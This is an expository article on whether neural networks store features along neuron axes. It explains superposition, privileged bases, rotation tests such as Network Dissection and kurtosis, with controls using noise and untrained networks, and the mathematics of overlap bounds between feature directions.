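# Neurons, feature directions and superposition: whether deep networks store features along their neuron axes

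## Neurons, directions and features: the terms and the question

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. In many layers, the network computes each number by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and applying a simple function of one variable, called the activation function. A *neuron* is one position on such a list, and its *activation* is the number at that position for a given input. Training sets the weights, and nobody specifies what each neuron is for. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find this out after training.

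Interpretability researchers started with single neurons. Some had an obvious meaning, such as the neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves, but others responded to seemingly unrelated things. Cammarata recalls the most famous of these, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more properties of its input than it has neurons, so it represents them with overlapping mixtures of neurons instead of giving each its own neuron. If that is right, single neurons are mostly the wrong place to look for these properties. Yet in many tests neurons are easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and researchers disagree about why. A layer of two neurons is enough to define most of the terms of that disagreement.

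### Two neurons, and two or five features

A layer with two neurons produces two activations for each input. Together they form the *activation vector* h = (h₁, h₂), which can be plotted as a point in a plane. A *basis* is a set of axes for describing points in a space. In the *neuron basis*, each axis corresponds to one neuron, so moving a point along the horizontal axis changes only neuron 1's activation. The same definitions apply to real layers, which have thousands of neurons and therefore thousands of axes.

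A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this text mentions a dog". Its *feature direction* is the direction in activation space along which the network stores the feature's strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper largely from the AI company Anthropic, write the activation vector as a sum,

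h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input and wᵢ is its direction. Working out whether a text is French may take a good deal of nonlinear computation; the sum only describes how the network stores the result. That networks store things this way is a hypothesis with decent support, and not a theorem. (The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, which turn each word into a vector: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".)

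The word "feature" is harder to define than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues consider counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary combinations such as "cat plus car". They also consider requiring that humans understand the property, but that would exclude anything humans have not yet understood. They lean towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and they concede that this is slightly circular. The circularity is a bigger problem for anyone asking whether features correspond to individual neurons, because the definition assumes that in a large enough network they do.

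Suppose the two-neuron layer stores "French" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). A French text that doesn't mention dogs gives the activation vector (1, 0), and a French text that does mention them gives (1, 1). Each neuron is *monosemantic*, meaning it responds to only one feature, so researchers could interpret the layer one neuron at a time.

Turning both directions anticlockwise by 45 degrees moves "French" to (0.71, 0.71) and "dog" to (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is one over the square root of two, rounded. French text now raises both neurons, and a dog lowers neuron 1 and raises neuron 2. Both neurons have become *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. The layer has lost no information, because each feature can still be read off as the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching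 entries. For a text that mentions a dog and is not French, the reading for "French" is correctly (−0.71)(0.71) + (0.71)(0.71) = 0. The two directions are still at right angles, and turning the plane back by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to only one of the two features again.

A rotated code can be useful. The product of two numbers x and y equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, so a layer that multiplies x and y benefits from having some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. If a researcher varied x alone and then y alone, each of these neurons would respond both times.

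A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so if the layer stores five features, some of their directions must overlap. If the five directions are spread evenly, like the points of a pentagon, each has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. A text with only the feature "French" at strength 1 then gives a reading of 1 for "French", 0.31 for two absent features and −0.81 for the other two. These false readings are called *interference*, which is error in reading one feature that comes from other active features with overlapping directions. *Superposition* is the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions, along overlapping directions.

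Whether such a layer is useful depends on how many features are active at once. If only one is ever active at a time, a later layer can subtract 0.31 from each reading and set any negative results to zero. This reduces the active feature's reading to 0.69 and the false readings to zero. If all five features are active at equal strength, the five directions cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), exactly as if none were present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that are *sparse*, meaning absent from most inputs.

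In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same three arrangements to explain how they define superposition. Rotating the plane changes what every neuron responds to but leaves the dot products between feature directions unchanged, so they define superposition by the directions rather than by the neurons. They also require that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy, which excludes overlapping directions from which the features can't be recovered.

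Superposition implies polysemantic neurons. Each stored feature has to move at least one neuron, so if there are more features than neurons, at least one neuron must respond to two of them. The reverse does not hold, as the 45-degree turn shows, though people have often assumed it does. A neuron that fires for poetry and for dice may belong to a layer in superposition, or to a layer with few features and tilted directions. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing the number of features and the angles between their directions, which cannot be determined from that neuron's behaviour alone. Experimenters know the features in toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues because they put them there, but nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model.

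### Local, sparse and distributed codes

This vocabulary is older than deep learning. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguished two ways a network can represent a set of things. A *local code* gives each thing its own neuron. In a *distributed code*, each thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many things. A *sparse code* lies between these, with a few neurons active for each thing.

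Hinton and colleagues argued for distributed codes because they help a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections of the neurons in its chimpanzee pattern. If the gorilla pattern shares many of those neurons, the network's predictions about gorillas change too, and a person who learned the same fact would probably revise their guess about gorillas in the same way. If each animal had its own neuron, the gorilla neuron's connections would not change. However, shared neurons can also cause interference. Hinton and colleagues noted that patterns at right angles to one another would prevent interference but would also eliminate generalisation, because the two are the same effect, called "interference" when the overlap does harm and "generalisation" when it helps.

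"Distributed" has since come to mean two different things. Elhage and colleagues separate them with a borrowed example of sixteen stimuli, made of four shapes in four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for the red triangle, one for the red square and so on. A code with four shape neurons and four colour neurons needs eight, and it is more distributed in the sense that it breaks each stimulus into independent parts. A binary code, in which each stimulus is a pattern of ons and offs, needs only four, since 2⁴ = 16. It is distributed in the sense that there are more items than neurons, and showing two items at once causes confusion. Of these codes, only the binary one resembles superposition. The rotated pair of features from the two-neuron layer is also a distributed code, since both neurons help represent each feature, but it involves no superposition.

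The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky contributed a chapter on how to interpret such models to the same pair of volumes, by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Smolensky (1986) for the claim that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons. Smolensky also used the word "superposition", but in a weaker sense. His 1990 definition, as reproduced in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), requires only that the representation of "A and B" be the sum of the representation of A and the representation of B. Two features on two separate neurons meet this definition, but the modern sense also requires the network to represent more features than it has dimensions.

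Sparse codes have a separate history in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field described small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few patterns from a larger set, which an algorithm learned from the photographs. Neuroscientists usually take this as a theory of what biological neurons do, in which the neurons are the sparse code and the outside world is the dense data. As Elhage and colleagues remark, interpretability researchers instead treat the activity of artificial neurons as the dense data and look for a sparse code underneath it.

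### Why the neuron axes are not arbitrary

The activation function is the reason to expect features on the neuron axes, even though turning the plane by 45 degrees loses nothing. The simplest common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Because the network applies it to each neuron separately, as an *elementwise nonlinearity*, the result depends on where the axes are.

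Rotating the point (1, −1) anticlockwise by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation then moves to (0.71, 0.71). The results differ, so ReLU does not commute with rotation in general. The only rotations and reflections that commute with ReLU are those that relabel the neurons. ReLU leaves a point on the positive side of a neuron axis, such as (1, 0), unchanged, so if the order made no difference, it would also leave the transformed point unchanged. The transformed point would then have no negative coordinates. This would have to hold for every neuron axis, and because the transformed axes are still at right angles to one another, it is possible only if they are the original axes, perhaps in a new order.

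ReLU leaves "French" and "dog" unchanged when they lie on the neuron axes. In the rotated code, a text that mentions a dog and is not French gives (−0.71, 0.71). ReLU turns that into (0, 0.71), and the old readings become 0.5 for "dog" and 0.5 for "French". The layer now mixes two features that did not overlap before. Adding a constant large enough to keep both sums positive would prevent this, but ReLU would then have no effect.

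In a layer with no activation function, a weight matrix V multiplies the activation vector h directly to give Vh. If we rotate h to Rh and replace V with VR⁻¹, where R⁻¹ undoes the rotation, the product is VR⁻¹Rh = Vh. This holds for every input and every rotation, so we could not tell from the network's behaviour which set of axes it was using.

A *privileged basis* is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. A ReLU layer's architecture makes its neuron axes a privileged basis, but a purely linear layer's architecture doesn't privilege any axes. A privileged basis encourages features to lie along its axes, though Elhage and colleagues stress that other pressures, including superposition, can outweigh this effect. Brains may be under a similar pressure. If firing uses energy, a code that keeps most neurons inactive uses less than its rotated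 equivalents.

### Where the neurons are in a language model

Both situations occur in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the *residual stream*. This vector is a running sum that starts with an embedding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that all the reading and writing is linear once the scaling before each layer has been folded into the weights. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In theory, then, the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, but some do stand out in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah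 (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

The neurons sit in the *MLP* (short for multilayer perceptron), the part of each transformer layer that has an elementwise nonlinearity. An MLP takes the residual stream vector, computes one weighted sum for each neuron, and applies the activation function. Each neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). So a neuron has a condition under which it fires and a single direction in which it pushes. Many recent models complicate the condition by computing two weighted sums per neuron, passing one through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplying the two together. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal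 and colleagues, 2026) takes this product as the neuron's activation. It can be negative, in which case the neuron pushes in the opposite direction, and its positive and negative sides may have different functions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions. If those neurons carry even moderately separate information, superposition in the stream is hard to avoid, but this doesn't prove that the MLPs have it too.

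A *sparse autoencoder* is a smaller model that researchers train on another model's activation vectors to find that model's feature directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a list of strengths, usually much longer than the vector itself. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training penalises both errors in rebuilding the original vector and the use of many nonzero strengths at once. The set of learned directions is called the dictionary, and each entry is a guess at a feature direction. Nothing in this method refers to the neuron axes, so a dictionary can in principle recover the tilted pair of features and the pentagon as readily as features that lie on single neurons. But it describes only what the layer holds at one point in the computation, not how the layer computed it.

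A *transcoder* is meant to capture that computation. It is also a wide, sparse model, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Each of its units therefore has a condition for firing and a direction in which it writes, like a neuron, and researchers can put the transcoder in the MLP's place and trace the model's workings through these units instead of the original neurons. However, Shi and colleagues caution that a substitute can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing the computation it replaces.

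### What makes neurons look special

For some years the field moved away from neurons and towards learned dictionaries. In the autumn of 2026, several groups argued for returning to neurons. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic polysemantic neurons, largely because the apparently unrelated things a neuron responds to usually developed from one another during training. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that its count of single-purpose neurons depends on what one counts as a single purpose.

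Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study what neurons write, whereas earlier work mostly studied what makes them fire. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron seems highly polysemantic judging by these unrelated inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

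Tigges and colleagues report that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one large model, chosen separately for each input, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

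Results like these show that neurons are usable, but not yet that features lie along the neuron axes. Activations can line up with the axes even in a two-neuron layer with no features. Suppose the layer's weighted sums are random noise, spread evenly in every direction around zero, and then pass through ReLU. A quarter of the points have two positive coordinates and do not move. Another quarter have two negative coordinates and move to (0, 0). The remaining half have one of each and move onto a neuron axis. *Axis alignment* is the degree to which activations or feature directions lie along the neuron axes, and these activations have plenty of it although they represent no features. Any *basis-sensitive test*, a measurement whose result changes when one rotates the activation space, is therefore liable to pick out the neurons as special.

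Noise passed through ReLU produces a pattern similar to the one that features aligned with the neuron axes would produce, and the optimiser can also make those axes special. A trained network's activations are not noise, however, and its later layers take ReLU's output as input, so the network could still use a pattern that ReLU creates. The question is whether neurons look special because features lie along their axes or because of what the nonlinearity does to any activity that passes through it.

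## Tests that compare neurons with rotated directions in trained networks

To test whether the neuron axes are special, researchers usually compute a score along each one, such as how closely the neuron's activation follows a labelled concept. They then rotate the activation space at random and compare the score along the new axes. Since a rotation loses no information, a lower score after it can only reflect how the activations lie relative to the axes.

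In the two-neuron layer with "French" on one neuron and "dog" on the other, the first neuron's correlation with "French" is 1. If the two features vary independently and by the same amount, neither axis correlates with "French" at more than 0.71 after a 45-degree rotation. In a layer of 1,000 neurons that each store one such feature, a random rotation lowers each feature's highest correlation with any axis to about 0.1. If features were fully aligned with the neuron axes, rotation would therefore cause a very large drop in the score. If they had no relation to the neuron axes, those axes would be like any other random set, and rotation would not change the score on average.

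### Judging directions by their top examples

Researchers often guess a neuron's meaning from the inputs that activate it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this for neurons in the high layers of image classifiers, then repeated the test with random directions. For each direction, they ranked images by the dot product of their activation vectors with a random vector. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a rounded top stroke. In AlexNet, which classifies photographs, the top images for neurons and for random directions also looked related. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lay in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual neurons. But they judged the images by eye and gave no numerical score.

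Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran a more careful version on BERT, a language model from Google. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources and took one 768-dimensional vector per sentence from the model's final layer. Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was the top ten for some direction or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for single coordinates (80%), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 random draws (14%). The top sentences therefore shared patterns far more often than random draws did, but single coordinates did no better than random directions. The samples were small enough that a true difference of nearly 20 percentage points could have gone undetected.

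The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. Along coordinate 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from Wikipedia described dated events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's space, where sentences on similar subjects lie close together and each source occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a subject, even if the direction has no consistent meaning elsewhere. The number of patterns also varied by annotator. One recorded 1.6 patterns per direction, while two others recorded fewer than 0.6.

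The same geometry could explain the results for digits and photographs. If similar images are close together, almost any direction will have a coherent set of top images, so we can't distinguish a feature direction from a random one by looking at them.

### Counting matched concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this kind of judgement with a count. Bau and colleagues assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels were marked pixel by pixel. A convolutional network applies each filter at every position in an image, so they treated each filter as one neuron with a map of activations. They marked the places where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the labelled region for each concept.

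The score for a neuron and a concept is the area that their two regions share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, a car fills 200 and they share 50, the score is 50/250 = 0.2. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if their score over the whole dataset was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share about 8% of their area, but other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

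Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. A full random rotation reduced the number of matched concepts by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotation need not affect what the network can do, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, checked this by retraining the upper layers of a scene classifier, which reached 51.9% accuracy on the original activations and 51.7% on the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of matched concepts dropped in both.

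One example from Bau and colleagues largely reconciles their result with the earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues. The top images along one rotated axis all seemed to show heads, but across the whole dataset that axis overlapped less with labelled heads than the best single neuron did. A rotated axis can therefore look coherent in its top images and still be a poor detector. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, where Bau and colleagues would also have seen little difference between neurons and rotated axes.

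The studies also tested different kinds of layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues call BERT's coordinates neurons, but these coordinates belong to the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that no operation singles out the axes there. A null result in BERT's final layer is therefore weak evidence about neurons in an MLP or a convolutional layer.

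Bau and colleagues considered two hypotheses: that interpretable concepts appear in most directions, or that learning converges on a special basis that puts them on single neurons. An 80% drop under random rotation is strong evidence against the first hypothesis but weaker evidence for the second, because the comparison cannot show why the neuron axes do better or whether some other set of axes would do better than they do.

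### Comparing neurons with the best available directions

Comparing neurons only with random directions is a weak test. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched for better directions in an early layer of ResNet50, another image classifier. They clustered the activation vectors, used the cluster centres as directions, and scored each direction with an automatic measure of the similarity between its five top images. The cluster directions scored higher than the 256 neurons, which is evidence that the neurons are not the best axes by this score. But clustering tends to find directions that point at groups of similar activation vectors, and the score is higher when the top images are similar, so the cluster directions had an advantage that has little to do with how the network uses them.

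In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the original axes of 12 language models' residual streams with random and optimised rotations. They tested the axes against labels and ratings that people had supplied: whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a noun names the right category, and how strongly a word evokes a sense or an emotion. For each label or rating, they picked the axis with the highest correlation on one part of the data and measured its correlation on another part.

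On average, the original axes gave higher correlations than random rotations for all five kinds of feature, with differences ranging from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for the sensory ratings. The original axes did better in all 12 models for grammar and in 9 of 12 for the emotional ratings. De Varda and colleagues then trained a rotation to maximise the match. This rotation did much better than the original axes in every model, and one rotation fitted to all 16 tasks together did as well as separate rotations for each task. They call the original axes "partially canonical".

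An optimised rotation has an advantage over the original axes because training starts from those axes and looks only for improvements. Measuring on new data guards against overfitting, however, and the size of the gap is still informative. The rotation had only 23 labels and ratings to match, and each model had hundreds of dimensions or more in which to place them. The result suggests that these properties can be read along directions that mostly lie well away from the axes. But the original axes did slightly better than random rotations, which is evidence that the residual stream's axes are not completely arbitrary.

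### Whether the network uses what a neuron seems to detect

All these scores measure how well an axis matches something people recognise, but a network might make little use of a neuron with an obvious meaning. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by setting neurons' activations to zero (ablation) and measuring how much the network's performance suffered. Their experiment did not compare the selectivity of neurons with that of rotated axes, but it bears on whether a high score along an axis means that the network relies on it.

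They measured how strongly each neuron favours one class of image with the index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean activation over all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A neuron that is active for only one class scores 1.

Selectivity was a poor guide to a neuron's importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by ablating it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs,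 highly selective neurons were no more important than the others.

Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each neuron's activations, lowered neurons' selectivity but increased the information they carried about the classes. Bau and colleagues had also found that batch normalisation reduced the number of matched concepts in their AlexNet, though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. A network can apparently perform well without representing recognisable content in single neurons.

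Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes and warned that their results might not extend to other features. Their index can also be high for a neuron that responds mostly to photographs outside its preferred class. Suppose a network sorts photographs into 1,000 equally common classes, and one neuron has an activation of 1 for 10% of cat photographs and 1% of all others, and 0 for the rest. The index is (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.10 + 0.01) = 0.82, yet about 99% of the photographs that activate the neuron do not show cats. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several selectivity measures, mainly on AlexNet, and found that they gave different results for the same neurons.

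Ablation can miss the importance of redundant neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, removing either one may do no harm even though the network needs at least one of them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that later work confirmed the result for single neurons, but that ablating many neurons together suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need class-selective neurons, and that learning them sometimes made performance worse. Their importance may depend on the stage of training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that they are important during the first passes through the training data.

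### How noise can make the neuron axes look special

Some tests avoid both labels and human judgement by looking only at the shape of the activations. A common choice is *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. For a quantity x with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])²,

where E means the average over inputs. The fourth power gives great weight to rare, extreme values. A Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3, and the amount above 3 is the *excess kurtosis*.

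Kurtosis is useful here because sparse features have high kurtosis. A feature that equals 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. Adding many independent features together gives a distribution closer to a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. If each neuron stores one sparse feature, the neurons should therefore have much higher kurtosis than random mixtures of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used this reasoning to look for special axes in the residual stream.

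High kurtosis along the neuron axes doesn't by itself show that features lie along them. Suppose the weighted sums going into a layer are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and contain no features. Before ReLU, the kurtosis is 3 in every direction. After ReLU, each neuron's activation has a mean of 0.399, a variance of 0.341 and a fourth central moment of 0.628, so its kurtosis is 0.628/0.341², or about 5.4.

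For independent neurons with the same distribution, the kurtosis along any direction of length 1 follows from its weights w₁, w₂, … on the neurons:

kurtosis = 3 + 2.4 × (w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + …).

A neuron axis has one weight of 1, so the sum in brackets is 1. A 45-degree mixture of two neurons has two weights of 0.71, whose fourth powers add up to 0.5. For a random direction in 100 dimensions, the sum averages about 0.03.

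| Direction | Kurtosis before ReLU | Kurtosis after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 3 | 5.4 |
| 45-degree mixture of two neurons | 3 | 4.2 |
| Typical random direction in 100 dimensions | 3 | 3.1 |

A researcher who ran the rotation test after ReLU in this untrained layer would find that the neuron axes stand out clearly, and more data would make the finding look firmer, even though the layer represents nothing.

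Kurtosis can also be low along a neuron that stores a feature. A feature present on half of inputs has a kurtosis of 1, and an equal mixture of two such features has a kurtosis of 2. If each neuron stored one of these features, a search for high kurtosis would select mixtures over the neurons. Kurtosis detects rare, large values, which are a good sign of a feature only if features are sparse and nothing else produces such values.

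The noise example does not explain the result from *Network Dissection*, because there is no reason to expect noise to line up with labelled cars or lamps, with or without ReLU. ReLU might still have exaggerated the difference between neurons and rotated directions if Bau and colleagues rotated the activations after applying it. ReLU preserves the order of a neuron's positive activations, whereas a rotated axis mixes the altered outputs of many neurons.

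### Controls that separate these explanations

The simplest control is to run the test on the weighted sums before the activation function. In the noise example, this removes the difference between neurons and rotated directions. If a difference remains in a real network, the current layer's activation function didn't create it, although it may have influenced the weights during training. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) removed the activation function before the layer under test and compared trained with untrained networks.

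Testing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a score arises without learning. De Varda and colleagues took pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed and tested how well the axes of one matched those of the other. Before training, the original axes had an average advantage of 0.003 over randomly rotated ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end, the advantage was 0.014, so most of it developed during training. Similarly, AlexNet's detectors for objects and their parts began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps, although the network used ReLU from the start.

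High scores in a trained network can be misleading without such a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each learned direction, then used the explanation to identify the words that activated that direction. In many settings the scores were similar for the trained and random networks, especially for the larger models. A random network still turns each word into a consistent vector, so a direction can respond reliably to a word without any learned computation. The directions from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Shi and colleagues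 cite a related control, in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several measures.

Neither control shows that later layers use the neuron axes. De Varda and colleagues fitted a linear readout for each linguistic property. In every model, the readout weights had higher kurtosis along the original axes than after random rotations, meaning that a few coordinates carried a larger share of the weight. Kurtosis here describes the readout's weights, whereas in the noise example it described the activations. But the researchers fitted these readouts themselves, and the model may use the same information in another way.

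*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) rotates the weights of neurons in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 to find directions with high kurtosis across the model's vocabulary. It then tests these directions by ablation. Removing one changed the neuron's activation on particular examples and preserved it on others, which is better evidence than kurtosis alone that the direction is a functional part of the neuron.

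To test neurons against rotated directions, a researcher could change the activations by the same amount along a neuron axis and along a rotated axis, then compare the effects on the output. The amounts need to match because a larger change usually does more damage whatever its direction. Because of redundancy, the researcher would still need to ablate groups of directions as well as single ones. This experiment could show that the network depends more on some axes than on others, but finding out why would require changing the training or the architecture.

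## The mathematics of storing more features than neurons

How many features a layer can store, and how accurately later layers can read them, depends on the angles between the feature directions. Rotating all the directions together leaves those angles unchanged, so nearly all of this mathematics is the same whether or not the features lie along the neuron axes. Below, m is the number of neurons in a layer and d is the number of features.

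### Signal and interference

To read feature i from the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, a later layer takes the dot product of h with a readout vector vᵢ:

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ, where the sum runs over every other feature j.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. In the pentagon of five features, each readout vector was the feature's own direction, but other choices are possible. Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), so their directions overlap by 0.6. The readout vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy", so there is no interference even though the directions overlap.

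Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a similar pair to separate the direction that stores a feature from the vector that reads it. They prove that the two can be almost at right angles. The overlap between one feature's readout vector and the other features' directions has to be small. A suitable choice of readout vectors removes the interference completely when there are at most m features and their directions are linearly independent, but no choice can do so for more than m features.

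### How much the directions must overlap

Suppose every feature direction has length 1, and let wᵢₐ be feature i's weight on neuron a. Add up the squared dot products of all pairs of directions, including each direction with itself. This total can also be written as a sum over pairs of neurons:

Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² = Σₐᵦ (Σᵢ wᵢₐwᵢᵦ)²,

because both sides expand into the same products. Every term on the right is a square, so dropping the terms with a ≠ b cannot increase the total. Each remaining term is the square of Σᵢ wᵢₐ², the total squared weight on neuron a. These m weights add up to d, because each of the d directions has length 1. The sum of the squares of m numbers that add up to d is smallest when they all equal d/m, and it is then m(d/m)² = d²/m. The directions' dot products with themselves account for d of this, which leaves

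Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. In the pentagon, each direction has overlaps of 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81 with the others. The squares of these add up to 1.5, which gives a total of 7.5 for all five directions. So no arrangement of five directions in a plane has less total squared overlap than the pentagon. An arrangement that reaches the bound is called a tight frame. The derivation uses the neuron axes, but any other set of perpendicular axes would give the same result.

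There are d(d − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap is at least the average. This gives the Welch bound:

largest |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, some pair of features must overlap by at least 0.030, a minimum given by the Welch bound. Increasing the number of features a hundredfold, to a million, raises the bound only to 0.032. The bound is not always attainable. For five directions in a plane it is 0.61, but arranging them as a regular pentagon gives a largest overlap of 0.81. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, note that an arrangement meets the Welch bound if and only if it is a tight frame whose overlaps are all the same size.

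### Two features on one axis

The effect of a given overlap depends on the decoder and on how often features are active together. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a single dimension, h, that stores one feature as +1 and another as −1. Each feature is independently on with probability p and off otherwise. The decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| First feature | Second feature | h | Decoder's estimates |
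|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Only the last row is wrong, and it occurs with probability p². Each feature therefore has a mean squared error of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so the decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance. This is 89% for features on 10% of the time and 99% for features on 1% of the time. Storing only the first feature and always estimating the second as 0 would give a total error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared dimension, so at p = 0.01 sharing has one-fiftieth of the error.

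A linear decoder can't do this. Each feature contributes half the variance of h, however rare the features are, so the squared correlation between h and either feature is exactly 1/2. A linear decoder can therefore explain at most half of either feature's variance.

The same limit applies to larger layers. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that a linear decoder's total squared error is at least d − m times that variance, so averaged across features, it explains at most m/d of the variance. If the features in the pentagon have variance 1, reading each along its own direction gives a total error of 7.5, and multiplying every reading by 0.4 reduces this to the minimum of 3.

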